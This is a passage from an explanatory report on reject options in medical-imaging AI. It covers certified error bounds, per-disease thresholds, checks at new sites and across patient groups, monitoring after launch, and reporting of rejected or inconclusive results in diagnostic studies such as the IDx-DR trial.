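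For each threshold, *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) tests the hypothesis that the true error rate is above the cap. For selective classification, the p-value is the probability of seeing no more errors than the model made if the true rate were exactly at the cap. The clinic's p-value is about 0.07 at 30% rejection and 0.003 at 40%. A Bonferroni correction for nine thresholds requires a p-value below 0.0056, so 40% passes and 30% does not, which agrees with the corrected bounds.

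Their other method, fixed-sequence testing, needs no correction. The clinic chooses an order before it looks at the calibration results, tests each threshold at the full 5% and stops at the first failure. If it starts at 80% rejection and moves towards accepting more, the bounds are 4.5%, 3.5%, 3.3%, 3.4% and 4.0%, and then 5.1%. It stops there and uses 40%, the last threshold that passed. If it starts at 90%, the strictest threshold, it certifies nothing, because the first bound relies on the fewest cases and is 7.6%.

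Testing from several starting points protects against this, but δ must be divided among them. Sesia and Svetnik use two starting points, which they derive from the model's own predicted risks. In an experiment with 5,000 calibration images, Angelopoulos and colleagues left out thresholds that accepted fewer than 25 images.

With probability at least 1 − δ, every threshold that *Learn then Test* approves has a true error rate within the cap. The clinic can choose the approved threshold with the fewest referrals. The guarantee holds even if the error rate sometimes rises as the threshold rises, which can happen with real data. The method can also enforce several caps at once, for example on all errors and on missed disease, by using the largest of their p-values at each threshold. It assumes that the cases are independent and come from the population the clinic will serve, and that the clinic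 chose the order for testing thresholds without using the calibration data.

### What a small calibration set can certify

*ShiftGuard* applied the plain correction to 315 combinations: five confidence scores, 21 thresholds for each and three sizes of calibration set. With 1,000 calibration images and a 5% cap, the chosen threshold for entropy accepted 846 images with 15 errors. The effect of the correction on the bound is easy to follow:

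| Number of rules corrected for | 95% bound for 15 errors in 846 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7% |
| 21 | 3.5% |
| 315 | 4.0% |

Even the full correction is practical here, because the bound grows slowly with the number of rules. This threshold accepted 84.8% of the test images with an error rate of 2.05%, far below the cap. The margin is wide partly because of the correction and partly because the thresholds were spaced far apart, with each step changing the rejection rate by about five percentage points.

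With only 250 calibration images, entropy could still certify the 5% cap, but at 70.8% coverage. The distance score and the combination of three signals could not certify it at any threshold. After correction for 315 rules, certification requires at least 171 accepted images with no errors, or 220 with one, so one or two confident mistakes are enough to rule it out. The distance and combined scores are both worse than entropy at ranking such mistakes. *ShiftGuard* records this outcome as "not certified" and leaves the error rate undefined. Reporting an error rate of zero when the system accepted no images would make a failure look like a perfect score.

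The guarantee covers all 315 rules at once, with 95% confidence over the draw of the calibration set. It applies to the error rate in the population, not to an individual image or one day's patients. It assumes that the network, the scores and the candidate thresholds were fixed before anyone used the calibration labels, and it no longer holds if the population changes.

Other methods guarantee only that the error rate will be within the cap on average over many possible calibration sets. *Bound-Aware Per-Organ Recall Risk Control for Multi-Organ CT Segmentation* (2026) warns that the two kinds of guarantee are not interchangeable. Under an average guarantee, one hospital's threshold could give 8% errors and another's 2%. A guarantee that probably holds for a hospital's own threshold is more useful if the hospital calibrates only once.

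### A limit for each disease

A cap on the overall error rate can hide missed disease, so *SCRIB* (Lin, Glass and colleagues) gives each class its own threshold. An image receives every label whose predicted probability reaches that label's threshold. The system accepts an image with exactly one label and rejects an image with several, and the reader can see from the competing labels why it was rejected. *SCRIB* searches for the thresholds that reject the fewest images while keeping each class's error rate within a target. This rate is measured among accepted images that truly belong to the class, so for a disease it is the share of accepted patients with the disease whom the model misses.

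Lin and colleagues compared SCRIB with Geifman and El-Yaniv's procedure, which caps only the overall error rate. With a 10% target on one collection of sleep recordings, class error rates exceeded the target by an average of 16.9 percentage points under the overall cap and 0.9 points under SCRIB. On chest X-rays the improvement was smaller, from 5.7 points to 3.7, and the results varied more because some classes had few images.

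These thresholds meet the targets on the data used to choose them, so SCRIB needs another held-out set for a formal upper bound on the error rate. The bound for each class depends on how many images of that class the system accepts, so the very small set that Lin and colleagues suggest is not enough for rare classes. They had 34 X-rays of COVID-19 to divide between validation and testing. Even if the system had accepted all 17 in one half and made no errors, the 95% bound would be 16%, well above the 10% target.

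The clinic has the same problem. At 30% rejection, the 12 misses among its 30 accepted diseased photographs put the upper bound on the miss rate at about 57%. Even if a model missed none, the clinic would need 59 accepted diseased photographs to certify a miss rate of at most 5%. If 10% of patients have the disease and the model accepts 30% of their photographs, the clinic must label nearly 2,000 photographs to get those 59. If 1% have it, the clinic must label nearly 20,000. Adding known cases to the calibration set reduces that number, but those cases must resemble the ones the clinic will see.

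Guaranteeing a limit for every disease at once requires even more accepted cases. *Bound-Aware Per-Organ Recall Risk Control for Multi-Organ CT Segmentation* certifies each of 12 organs separately and notes that a joint guarantee would require dividing δ by 12. For 12 diseases and a 5% limit, the minimum number of accepted cases per disease, assuming no errors among them, would rise from 59 to 107.

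### Fixing the threshold or fixing the rate

All these certificates apply to a fixed threshold, but the rejection rate at that threshold may differ on new data. If a clinic adopts the threshold that rejected 40% of its calibration photographs, it would usually reject the photographs of between 13 and 27 patients in a session of 50. Geifman and El-Yaniv's tables show similar variation in larger datasets, where one threshold accepted 57.4% of calibration images and 59.5% of test images.

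The alternative is to reject the least confident 40% of every batch. This makes the readers' workload predictable, but the threshold then moves with the difficulty of the batch. Suppose the photographs in the four least confident bands grow from 40% to 60% of the total, while the error rate in each band stays the same:

| Rule | Usual mix: rejected | Usual mix: error rate | Harder mix: rejected | Harder mix: error rate |
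|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold | 40% | 2.7% | 60% | 2.7% |
| Fixed rate | 40% | 2.7% | 40% | 5.6% |

Fixing the threshold gives readers more work but keeps the accepted answers as safe as before. Fixing the rejection rate instead avoids the extra work, but errors exceed the 5% cap and a patient's referral depends on who else is in the batch. A clinic that has promised a limit on errors should therefore fix the threshold and keep some spare reading capacity.

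Many published results use a fixed rejection rate. Albzour and Lam, for example, keep a chosen fraction of the test predictions, taking the most confident first, and report the error rate among them. This is a fair way to compare how well models rank their errors. But the cutoff comes from the test images, so the result does not show how a threshold chosen beforehand would have performed.

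## Checking that the rate holds at a new site and for every patient group

The bounds for a threshold apply only to patients like those in the calibration set. A hospital with different scanners, staff or patients has to measure for itself how many images the threshold rejects and how many wrong answers remain.

### A thyroid model on outside scans

Sadib and colleagues tested a model on new data without changing the model or its thresholds. Its five networks each estimate the probability that a thyroid nodule on an ultrasound image is malignant. The system first applies a disagreement rule, which sends the image to a radiologist if the estimates differ too much. It then applies a probability rule to the remaining images, suggesting a needle biopsy if the average estimate is high, suggesting no biopsy if it is low, and sending the image to a radiologist if it is in between.

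In each of five folds, the researchers used 400 images to set the thresholds. They let 80% of these images pass the disagreement rule, then chose probability thresholds so that at least 95% of biopsy suggestions and 98% of no-biopsy suggestions were correct. On the 5,000 test images, the system sent 31.1% to a radiologist, more than the 20% that the disagreement rule was set to defer, because the probability rule deferred images too. The share ranged from 22.9% to 39.3% across folds, even though all the images came from one collection. The threshold for "no biopsy" varied from 0.01 to 0.38, which suggests that 400 images were too few to set it reliably.

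The researchers then trained a final group of networks on the same collection, fixed its thresholds and tested it on 614 images from a different collection. AUC fell from 0.94 to 0.79.

| | Original images, 80% target | Outside images, 80% target | Outside images, 50% target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sent to a radiologist | 31.1% | 63.0% | 83.7% |
| Biopsy suggested | 60.0% | 36.0% | 15.3% |
| No biopsy suggested | 8.9% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
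| Biopsy suggestions that were right | 95.1% | 62.4% | 76.6% |

Comparing the study's main external result, 83.7%, with 31.1% would exaggerate the effect of the new data, because with a 50% target the disagreement rule alone should send about half the images to radiologists even on familiar data. The rule sent 79.5% of the outside images. At the 80% target, where the two collections can be compared directly, the share sent to radiologists doubled on the outside images.

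The suggestions also became much less reliable. At the 80% target, 83 of the 227 suggestions on outside images were wrong (37%), compared with 162 of 3,443 (4.7%) on the original images. All 83 were biopsies suggested for benign nodules.

Part of this increase comes from the mix of patients, since 71.5% of the original images showed malignant nodules but only 38.4% of the outside ones did. If the system had suggested biopsies for each kind of nodule at the same rate as before, about 83% of its suggestions would still have been right. Only 62.4% were, because the model was also worse at distinguishing benign from malignant nodules in the outside images. It suggested a biopsy for 22% of benign nodules, up from 10%, and for 58% of malignant ones, down from 80%.

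Image preparation may have contributed. The researchers cropped the original images using boxes drawn around the nodules and the outside images using detailed outlines, and they could not separate the effect of this difference from the effects of the others. A hospital should rule out differences in cropping, resizing and file format before concluding that its scanners or patients are the cause.

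Other thresholds did not solve the problem. Sadib and colleagues tried five targets from 50% to 95%, and at most 77.3% of biopsy suggestions were right. The system sent 74.3% of images to radiologists at the 90% target, more than the 63.0% it sent at the 80% target. The disagreement rule was looser at the 90% target, so the probability threshold for suggesting a biopsy must have been stricter. At every target, the system advised against a biopsy for only six images. All six nodules were benign, but six cases are too few to rule out an error rate as high as 39%.

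### Visible and hidden shift

Dataset shift can raise the rejection rate, the error rate among accepted images, or both. Suppose the clinic uses the threshold that rejected 40% of its 1,000 photographs at two new sites:

| | Original clinic | Site A | Site B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Rejected | 400 | 600 | 400 |
| Errors in the accepted set | 16 | 11 | 48 |
| Error rate in the accepted set | 2.7% | 2.8% | 8.0% |

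Site A has a staffing problem because its readers have 200 extra photographs to review. They will notice within days, but the accepted answers are as reliable as before. At site B, the accepted answers contain three times as many errors, but the workload is ordinary, so nobody will notice until someone checks those answers.

Site B's situation can arise whenever unfamiliar images receive high confidence scores. The RETFound retinopathy model described earlier rejected about 20% of photographs in both collections but missed hundreds of diseased cases in only one, so a clinic that tracked only the rejection rate would not have noticed the difference.

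The thyroid system had both problems at once, so a rising rejection rate doesn't show that the reject option is containing the errors. It may be only one sign of a wider failure. Konuk and colleagues' ovarian tumour models also needed more referrals at unfamiliar hospitals, but combining the models with doctors still helped there.

### Photographs too poor to read

Image quality can change when a system moves from the laboratory to a clinic. In *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed nurses at 11 clinics in Thailand who used Google's system to screen retinal photographs for diabetic retinopathy. The system rejected photographs below a quality threshold, which amounted to more than a fifth of them, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab*. The model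 was trained on high-quality scans, but the nurses photographed dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light.

Patients whose photographs were rejected had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for people who had no car or could not easily take time off work. Nurses were frustrated when they thought the rejected photographs showed healthy eyes, and they sometimes lost time retaking or editing them. Slow internet connections caused further delays. One nurse said patients had waited since 6 a.m. and the clinic could screen only ten in the first two hours.

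The researchers then changed what happened after a rejection. Eye specialists began to review ungradable photographs alongside the patient's medical records, and patients travelled only if the specialist thought it necessary (Beede, 2020, *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*). This made a rejection less of a burden for patients without lowering the standard for photographs.

The problem persisted in later studies. In *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, Thai clinics screened 7,651 patients and referred 31.5% for retinopathy, swelling at the centre of the retina, poor sight or ungradable photographs. Retinal Physician's *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy* reports that the system in this study rejected between 8% and 39% of images. If a service staffed for 8% and the rate was 39%, it would have almost five times as many rejected images to handle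 as it expected.

Staff and equipment explain some of this variation. The Hospitalist describes a comparison at Temple University in the United States, where 42.5% of retinal photographs taken in primary care were ungradable, compared with 14.5% in specialist clinics. The specialist clinics had a trained photographer, while medical assistants took the photographs in primary care. The patients also differed, so training may not account for the whole gap.

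Widening the pupils with eye drops can reduce the number of ungradable photographs. *Diagnostic test accuracy of diabetic retinopathy screening by physician graders* followed 700 patients photographed with a handheld camera. The share with at least one eye that a human grader could not assess fell from 31.0% before the drops to 11.4% afterwards. At the Mayo Clinic, staff gave the drops only when the first photograph was ungradable, according to the American Academy of Ophthalmology (2023). Seminara, in *Reliable AI System for DR Screening*, describes the resulting image quality as excellent. With this approach, most patients don't need the drops, and those who do may avoid a second appointment.

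Patients with poor photographs may also be more likely to have disease. In *Deep learning from “passive feeding” to “selective eating” of real-world data*, 24.6% of poor-quality photographs from one eye centre showed leakage or deposits in the retina that needed a referral, compared with 7.2% of good ones. If patients whose photographs are rejected never reach a human reader, screening will miss some who need a referral.

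Many patients whose images are rejected may never see an eye specialist. In a randomised trial of young people with diabetes, cited in Retinal Physician, everyone offered AI screening on the spot completed an eye examination, but only 22% of those referred to an eye specialist did. If the clinic referred 200 patients with rejected images and 22% kept their appointments, 156 would remain undiagnosed. The joint error rate would not include this loss, because it is calculated as if somebody reads every rejected image.

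A clinic can seldom predict any of this from published accuracies. *Artificial intelligence for diabetic retinopathy in low-income and middle-income countries* reviewed 31 tests of identifiable AI systems on outside data, and most of the tests had excluded ungradable images. In the tests that kept them, the AI systems called more images ungradable than human graders did.

### Gaps between groups of patients

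A threshold that works on average can fail a particular group. Suppose 200 of the clinic's 1,000 photographs come from patients aged 75 or over, and the clinic rejects 40% overall:

| | Under 75 | 75 or over |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 800 | 200 |
| Errors with no rejection | 60 (7.5%) | 40 (20%) |
| Photographs accepted | 520 | 80 |
| Rejection rate | 35% | 60% |
| Errors in the accepted set | 7 (1.3%) | 9 (11.3%) |

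The overall error rate of 2.7% is well below the clinic's 5% cap, but the rate for older patients is 11.3%. Rejection raises the ratio of older patients' error rate to younger patients' from 2.7 to more than eight, and the model also rejects more of the older patients' photographs.

Some difference in error rates is unavoidable when a model is less accurate for one group before any rejection. To find out whether rejection makes the difference worse, Jones and colleagues compare the model with a group-neutral reference. The reference keeps the same number of right and wrong answers as the model, but picks them at random from all the right and all the wrong answers. In the clinic's case, it keeps 584 of the 900 right answers and 16 of the 100 wrong ones. Its expected error rate is 2.0% for younger patients and 5.8% for older ones. The model's error rate for older patients is 11.3%, nearly twice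 the reference's, so rejecting cases by its confidence score puts older patients at a disadvantage.

The mechanism depends on how confident the errors are. As the threshold rises from its lowest setting, the model first rejects borderline answers, about half of which are wrong. The neutral reference removes wrong answers from each group in proportion to that group's share of the errors. To keep up with it, the model needs enough borderline answers in the less accurate group. Jones and colleagues proved that, if both groups start with more than 50% accuracy, the condition is

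(density of borderline answers, other patients) / (density of borderline answers, worst group) ≤ (error rate, other patients) / (error rate, worst group)

For the clinic, the right side is 7.5 / 20, so borderline answers would have to be at least 2.7 times as common among older patients. That is unlikely if the model makes its extra errors in this group with high confidence. Jones and colleagues found that the condition rarely held in simulations.

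Their experiment on 156,848 chest X-rays shows the effect in medical images. The X-rays were grouped by whether the patient had fluid around the lung and whether they had a chest tube or other support device. The networks did worst on patients with fluid but no device, because of the chest-tube shortcut described earlier. For this group, they did worse than the neutral reference at every threshold.

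Rejecting inputs can widen the accuracy gap between groups even when accuracy rises in every group. On a set of sentence pairs, reducing coverage from 100% to 50% raised accuracy from 65% to 75% in the worst group and from 77% to 95% in the next worst. The gap between them grew from 12 to 20 percentage points.

Retraining the networks for their worst group largely removed the problem. That group then roughly matched the reference, though a small gap remained on the chest X-rays. Jones and colleagues did not consider the burden that rejection places on patients. In the Thai clinics, for example, a group with more rejected photographs would also have had to make more journeys.

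Retinal Physician describes a more recent test of eight retinal screening systems on 201,438 screening visits in North East London. Each system's results typically varied by less than 2% across age, sex, ethnicity and deprivation. This suggests that the systems detect disease about equally well across these groups, but it doesn't show whether they rejected some groups' photographs more often.

In *Threshold optimization in AI chest radiography analysis*, Rudolph, Huemmer and colleagues (2025) found a much larger difference between inpatients and outpatients. At the manufacturer's threshold for raising an alert, the software detected fluid around the lung in 76.3% of affected inpatients but only 46.8% of affected outpatients. These figures are imprecise because they come from about 93 inpatients and 47 outpatients, but a gap of about 30 percentage points is hard to attribute to chance.

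A hospital should therefore require an accuracy-rejection curve for each group, along with the group's rejection rate at the threshold the hospital plans to use. The groupings should include age, sex, ethnicity, camera, site and whether the patient is already receiving treatment. For retinal photographs, a score for how dark the retina's background is can describe variation in pigmentation better than ethnic labels, because pigmentation overlaps heavily between ethnic groups.

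The curves are less precise for small patient groups. With 9 errors among 80 accepted photographs, the 95% upper bound on older patients' error rate is about 19%. Their rejection rate is easier to measure because it uses all 200 photographs and needs no diagnoses.

If the model's error rate is too high for one group, the hospital can try a stricter threshold for that group. This works only if the model's errors on the group have lower confidence scores than its correct answers. On a set of celebrity photographs, Jones and colleagues found that accuracy in the worst-performing group fell as the threshold rose. If this happens with a patient group, human readers should review all of that group's images until the developer has improved the model.

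### A local check before launch

A hospital can find out most of what it needs before the model affects any patient:

1. Run the model silently on every image for several weeks, including blurred and badly lit ones. This gives the rejection rate for each camera, site and patient group without any new diagnoses.
2. Ask readers to diagnose a random sample of the accepted images without seeing the model's answers. If the true error rate is 2.7%, the clinic needs about 500 accepted photographs, or roughly 830 in total, for an 80% chance of showing that it is below 5%.
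3. Add known cases of disease, because a random sample may contain very few. Use them to estimate missed disease, and keep them out of the overall error rate.
4. Send the rejected images through the planned route and record how long reading takes, how many patients need another photograph and how many attend a follow-up appointment.
5. Compare the results with limits that the hospital wrote down beforehand, overall and for each group.

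Rudolph and colleagues used a similar combination of data to choose alert thresholds. They measured sensitivity on 563 X-rays selected to include plenty of disease, then ran the software on 15,786 consecutive X-rays from one hospital to see how many alerts each threshold would produce. An expert also read 400 randomly chosen X-rays from the second set, half from inpatients and half from outpatients.

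For outpatients, the new threshold raised sensitivity for lung fluid from 46.8% to 87.2%, but it also raised the share of X-rays with an alert from 10.6% to 44.0%. That is about 33 more alerts per 100 outpatients to find 9 or 10 more cases. The hospital can judge whether this is worthwhile only because it measured the alert rate on its own patients.

Their rule for choosing the threshold is less useful. It lowers the threshold until gaining another percentage point of sensitivity would add more than one percentage point of alerts. This one-to-one trade-off does not reflect how harmful a missed case is, and Rudolph and colleagues treat the result as an upper limit. A hospital can instead use their curves with its own trade-off between missed cases and alerts.

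### Monitoring after launch

The rejection rate is the easiest thing to monitor, since the system can count rejections automatically. If the clinic photographs 250 patients a week and expects to reject 40%, chance alone will rarely move the weekly rate outside 31–49%. Over four weeks, the range narrows to about 35–45%, which makes a gradual change easier to detect. A fall below the range deserves as much attention as a rise above it, because the model may now be assigning high confidence to images that used to get low confidence.

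Counting rejections separately for each camera, site and patient group helps to locate the cause of a rise. A rise on one camera suggests a dirty lens, a new setting or untrained staff. In The Hospitalist's report on the Temple clinics, a retina specialist calls ungradable photographs a "fixable" problem if photographers receive training and continued monitoring.

Only an audit of accepted cases can detect hidden shift. Retinal Physician describes an evaluation of 20,258 screening visits in England in which human graders checked every case the software marked as diseased and a random 10% of those it cleared. The sample must be random because an audit of only the least confident answers would miss confident mistakes.

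A small clinic that audits 10% of accepted photographs can be slow to detect a rise in the error rate. At a 40% rejection rate, the clinic accepts about 150 photographs a week and would audit 15. Suppose it investigates whenever the last 150 audited photographs contain 9 or more errors. If the error rate is still 2.7%, this will happen by chance about 2% of the time. If the error rate has risen to 8%, the clinic has about an 85% chance of detecting it, but only after ten weeks. By then the model will have made about 120 errors instead of the 40 expected at 2.7%. Auditing 30% would shorten the wait to a little over three weeks.

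A new site could audit every image at first, as specialists did in the Thai prospective study and human readers did at the Mayo Clinic, then move to a random sample once it has enough cases to confirm its error rate. It should also trace patients whose disease is found later, since an auditor can miss the same subtle sign as the model.

The hospital should agree in advance what each finding will lead to, so that nobody adjusts the threshold simply to clear a backlog:

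| Finding | First response | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Rejection rate too high, audit normal | Check lighting, cameras, training and image processing; find more reading time | Leave unchanged |
| Rejection rate too low | Check for software changes and a different mix of patients; enlarge the audit | Leave unchanged until the audit is complete |
| Too many errors in the audit | Send all images to readers and look for a common cause | Suspend, then recalibrate |
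| Too many errors in one group | Send that group's images to readers | Suspend for that group |
| New camera, model version or patient population | Repeat the local check | Confirm before further use |

To reset the threshold, the hospital needs recent labelled cases from its own patients. Some can come from the audit that found the problem, but the final test needs new cases. If no threshold meets the error cap at a workable rejection rate, as happened with the thyroid system's biopsy suggestions on outside images, the hospital should stop using the model until its developer has retrained it.

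## Writing the rule into a study and reporting rejected images

A hospital can make a weak model look acceptable by choosing the rejection threshold after seeing the results, dropping inconvenient patients, or retaking photographs until one passes. A protocol prevents this by fixing these choices in writing before anyone sees the study data.

This example is for the clinic's ten-band model, using the threshold that rejected 40% of its calibration photographs. The study will enrol 1,000 new patients, with one photograph each.

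| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model | Version 2.1, with no changes during the study |
| Confidence score | Largest class probability |
| Threshold | Accept at 0.92 or above, reject below |
| Expected rejection rate | 40%, with 36–44% plausible by chance |
| Upper limit on rejection | 45%, the most the readers can take; above this, the clinic will not adopt the model at this threshold |
| Blurred photographs | One retake at the same visit; the second photograph counts, and the clinic records both |
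| Rejected patients | An ophthalmologist reads the photograph within a week; if it is unreadable, the patient has an eye examination, and the clinic phones anyone who misses it |
| Main measure | Error rate in the accepted set; the model passes if the one-sided 95% upper bound is below 5% |
| Second measure | Patients with retinopathy whom the model wrongly clears, as a share of all patients with retinopathy, rejected ones included |
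| True diagnosis | Two specialists examine every patient, accepted or rejected, without seeing the model's answer |
| Analysis of rejected patients | Counts by diagnosis, reason, camera and age group; readers' errors; share of patients who complete follow-up |

If the model accepts 600 patients, it can make up to 20 errors and still pass. With a true error rate of 2.7%, it has about an 87% chance of passing. The second measure has no pass mark because the study expects only about 100 patients with retinopathy, too few to certify a tight limit. A larger study should set a pass mark for this measure too.

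The most expensive data to collect are the true diagnoses of all rejected patients. Without these diagnoses, the clinic cannot tell how many rejected patients have the disease or how often the readers miss it.

### A third row for "no result"

Medical tests gave unclear results long before AI. The usual table for a diagnostic test has one row for positive results and one for negative results, with no place for unclear ones. *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies*, a review of methods, reports that Simel and colleagues proposed a third row, divided like the others into patients with and without the disease.

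*Diagnostic accuracy studies* (Shinkins, Thompson and colleagues, 2013) distinguishes invalid results from valid but inconclusive ones. An overexposed photograph gives an invalid result, and a retake may fix it. A sharp photograph with a low confidence score gives a valid inconclusive result, and a second photograph would probably score low too. The paper puts only valid inconclusive results in the third row and reports invalid ones separately. For a screening clinic, showing both in the table with the reasons is simpler, because the patient leaves without a diagnosis either way.

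Many researchers leave out patients whose test results are unclear or missing. Shinkins and colleagues gathered 22 reviews covering 1,156 studies of diagnostic tests, and only 35% of the studies explicitly reported such results.

Suppose the clinic tries a different product that gives no result when a photograph is poor. Of 1,000 new patients, 100 have retinopathy:

| | Retinopathy | No retinopathy |
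|---|---|---|
| Software reports disease | 69 | 33 |
| Software reports no disease | 6 | 792 |
| No result | 25 | 75 |
| Total | 100 | 900 |

The clinic can count the third row in four ways:

| Treatment of "no result" | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Left out | 69 / 75 = 92% | 792 / 825 = 96% |
| Counted as "disease" | 94 / 100 = 94% | 792 / 900 = 88% |
| Counted as "no disease" | 69 / 100 = 69% | 867 / 900 = 96% |
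| Counted as wrong for every patient | 69 / 100 = 69% | 792 / 900 = 88% |

The last row is called an intention-to-diagnose analysis. It counts a patient without a result as a missed case if they have the disease and as a false alarm if they are healthy. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, a guide to avoiding bias, recommends it to keep studies from overestimating accuracy.

A brochure could truthfully advertise 92% sensitivity, although the software detected only 69 of the 100 cases. How misleading that is depends on what happens to the other 25 patients. If doctors later find the disease in a share a of them, the sensitivity of the whole programme is

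(69 + 25a) / 100

This reaches 92% only if a is 0.92, and is 81.5% if half of the 25 get a diagnosis. Leaving patients out therefore amounts to assuming that follow-up detects disease as well as the software does on good photographs.

Omitting inconclusive results can distort other measures more than it distorts sensitivity. Shinkins and colleagues give the example of CT urography, a scan of the urinary tract, as a test for bladder cancer. The scan was inconclusive for 111 patients, or 15%. When these patients were left out, 99% of positive results were correct. But patients with an inconclusive scan would need a camera examination of the bladder, as would patients with a positive one. Counting both groups as positive lowers the share of correct positive results to 58%, while sensitivity barely changes, from 94% to 95%.

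### Unreadable scans of the heart

In 2012, Schuetz, Schlattmann and Dewey published a study in the BMJ that measured the effect of leaving out unreadable scans in coronary CT angiography, which looks for narrowed heart arteries. They found 120 eligible studies with 10,287 patients, but could count the results both with and without the unreadable scans in only 26 of them, with 2,298 patients. The work is also the basis of a thesis, *Die Sechsfeldertafel in Kombination mit einer Intention-to-Diagnose Herangehensweise* (Schütz, 2013).

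| | Unreadable scans left out | Unreadable scans counted as wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 98.2% | 92.7% |
| Specificity | 87.4% | 76.2% |
| Area under the receiver operating characteristic curve | 0.99 | 0.93 |
| Positive likelihood ratio | 9.1 | 4.4 |
| Negative likelihood ratio | 0.02 | 0.09 |

The specificities come from *A trivariate meta-analysis of diagnostic studies accounting for prevalence and non-evaluable subjects* (Ma, Suri and Chu, 2014), which reanalyses the same 26 studies. The change in the negative likelihood ratio matters because doctors use the scan to rule out disease. For a patient with a 50% chance of disease before the scan, a negative result would leave a 2% chance by the first count and 8% by the second. The 2% figure is the right one for a patient with a readable negative scan, because the 8% figure also reflects diseased patients who never received a negative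 result.

Older scanners caused part of the loss in accuracy. In *The effectiveness of coronary computed tomography angiography and functional testing*, a later analysis of coronary CT, most of the unreadable results came from studies that used older scanners. A hospital with a modern scanner might lose less accuracy by counting unreadable results.

Ma and colleagues object that the intention-to-diagnose analysis is too harsh. In their simulations, it underestimated both sensitivity and specificity by about 12% when a tenth of results were missing at random, while excluding the patients with missing results gave nearly correct estimates. Excluding patients works if, among those with the same disease status, a missing result is no more likely to have been wrong than any other. Results lost to spilled urine samples meet this condition, but results rejected by a confidence threshold do not,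 because the threshold is meant to reject the answers most likely to be wrong.

The intention-to-diagnose analysis also works poorly when a model rejects images deliberately. At a rejection rate of 30%, counting the clinic's 70 referred patients with retinopathy as missed would lower the ten-band model's sensitivity from 60% to 18%. Neither figure describes how patients fare, because a reader sees all 70. The main analysis should follow the rejected patients to their final diagnosis, and the intention-to-diagnose result can serve as the worst case.

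### The trial of IDx-DR

IDx-DR is software that detects diabetic retinopathy that is worse than mild, without a human reader. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) tested it on people with diabetes at ten primary care sites in the United States. An outside firm locked the software before the trial and kept the manufacturer from accessing it. Staff who had never photographed eyes took the pictures after four hours of training. If three attempts failed, they widened the patient's pupils with drops and tried up to three more times.

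A specialist reading centre established the true diagnosis for 852 participants, and the software gave a result for 819 of them, or 96.1%. Abràmoff and colleagues call this share "imageability". Their abstract lists it among the prespecified endpoints, though the primary outcomes were sensitivity and specificity. The manufacturer's test plan required staff to obtain four good photographs from at least 80% of the people they imaged, according to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decision summary reproduced in Innolitics' *IDx-DR*.

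The high share depended on repeat attempts and drops. Only 64.7% of participants completed the photographs at the first attempt, and 23.6% needed drops, without which they would have had no result. A published rejection rate is therefore hard to interpret unless the study also reports the number of retakes and the share of patients who received drops.

Ten of the 33 participants without a result had the disease. The published counts allow three calculations:

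| Treatment of the 33 participants | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Left out | 173 / 198 = 87.4% | 556 / 621 = 89.5% |
| Counted as referrals | 183 / 208 = 88.0% | 556 / 644 = 86.3% |
| Counted as wrong | 173 / 208 = 83.2% | 556 / 644 = 86.3% |

The trial's headline figures, 87.2% and 90.7%, exclude the 33 participants and include statistical adjustments. In the worst case, sensitivity falls below the trial's goal of 85%, but its 95% interval stays above 75%, the level the formal test had to rule out. Abràmoff and colleagues report their own worst case of 80.7%, but it concerns 40 people without a completed reference grading, so it does not show the effect of the software's rejections.

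Of the 73 participants missing from the trial's main analysis, 46.6% were Black, compared with 28.2% of the 819 included. Abràmoff and colleagues report no significant difference by race, but a gap this large between Black participants and everyone else would occur by chance in only about 1 in 1,000 trials. More than half of the 73 lacked a reference grading, so the software may not be responsible for the gap. A breakdown by race of the 33 rejected participants would help to show whether it is.

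In April 2018, IDx-DR became the first autonomous AI diagnostic system that the FDA had authorised in any field of medicine. The product carries a warning that clinics should immediately retest or refer anyone who doesn't get a result, because they may have sight-threatening retinopathy. If every referred patient attends, the middle row of the table shows how the system performs in practice.

### What guidelines and regulators require

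Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues (2025), in *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence*, set out the minimum that a study of an AI diagnostic test should report. *The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist* has 40 numbered items, several of which apply to rejection:

| Item | What authors should report |
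|---|---|
| 15c | The cutoffs or result categories, the reasons for them, and whether the authors chose them in advance |
| 19 | How they handled indeterminate results |
| 20 | How they handled missing data |
| 24 | A diagram of the flow of participants |
| 30 | A table of the test's results against the true diagnoses |

A study could satisfy item 19 by stating in one sentence that it excluded all rejected images. The diagram and the table are more useful because together they can show how many patients were excluded and how many of them had the disease. No item specifically requires a rejection rate or an accuracy-rejection curve.

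Two other guidelines cover clinical trials of AI. SPIRIT-AI, published in *Guidelines for clinical trial protocols for interventions involving artificial intelligence*, requires protocols to set a minimum standard for input data and a procedure for inputs that fall short, including any change to the patient's care. CONSORT-AI, published in *Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence*, requires the finished report to describe how the researchers handled such inputs and how much data was missing. Both requirements concern poor or unavailable data, so researchers could meet them without mentioning sharp images that the model rejected for low confidence.

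Compliance is also weak. *Concordance of randomised controlled trials for artificial intelligence interventions* found that trials reported the CONSORT-AI item on poor-quality inputs relatively badly. *Reporting Gaps and Challenges in Randomized Trials of Generative AI*, a review of trials of newer systems, found that none of the reports to which the item applied covered it.

In its 2007 guidance on reporting studies of diagnostic tests, the FDA warns that discarding unclear results will probably bias the estimates. One option is to calculate performance twice, counting unclear results first as positive and then as negative, which gives the second and third rows of the clinic's four-way comparison. The FDA also asks for the number of unclear results among patients with and without the disease. It advises against correcting labels only where a test and its comparison disagree, but Neto and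 colleagues did this with the bowel slides.

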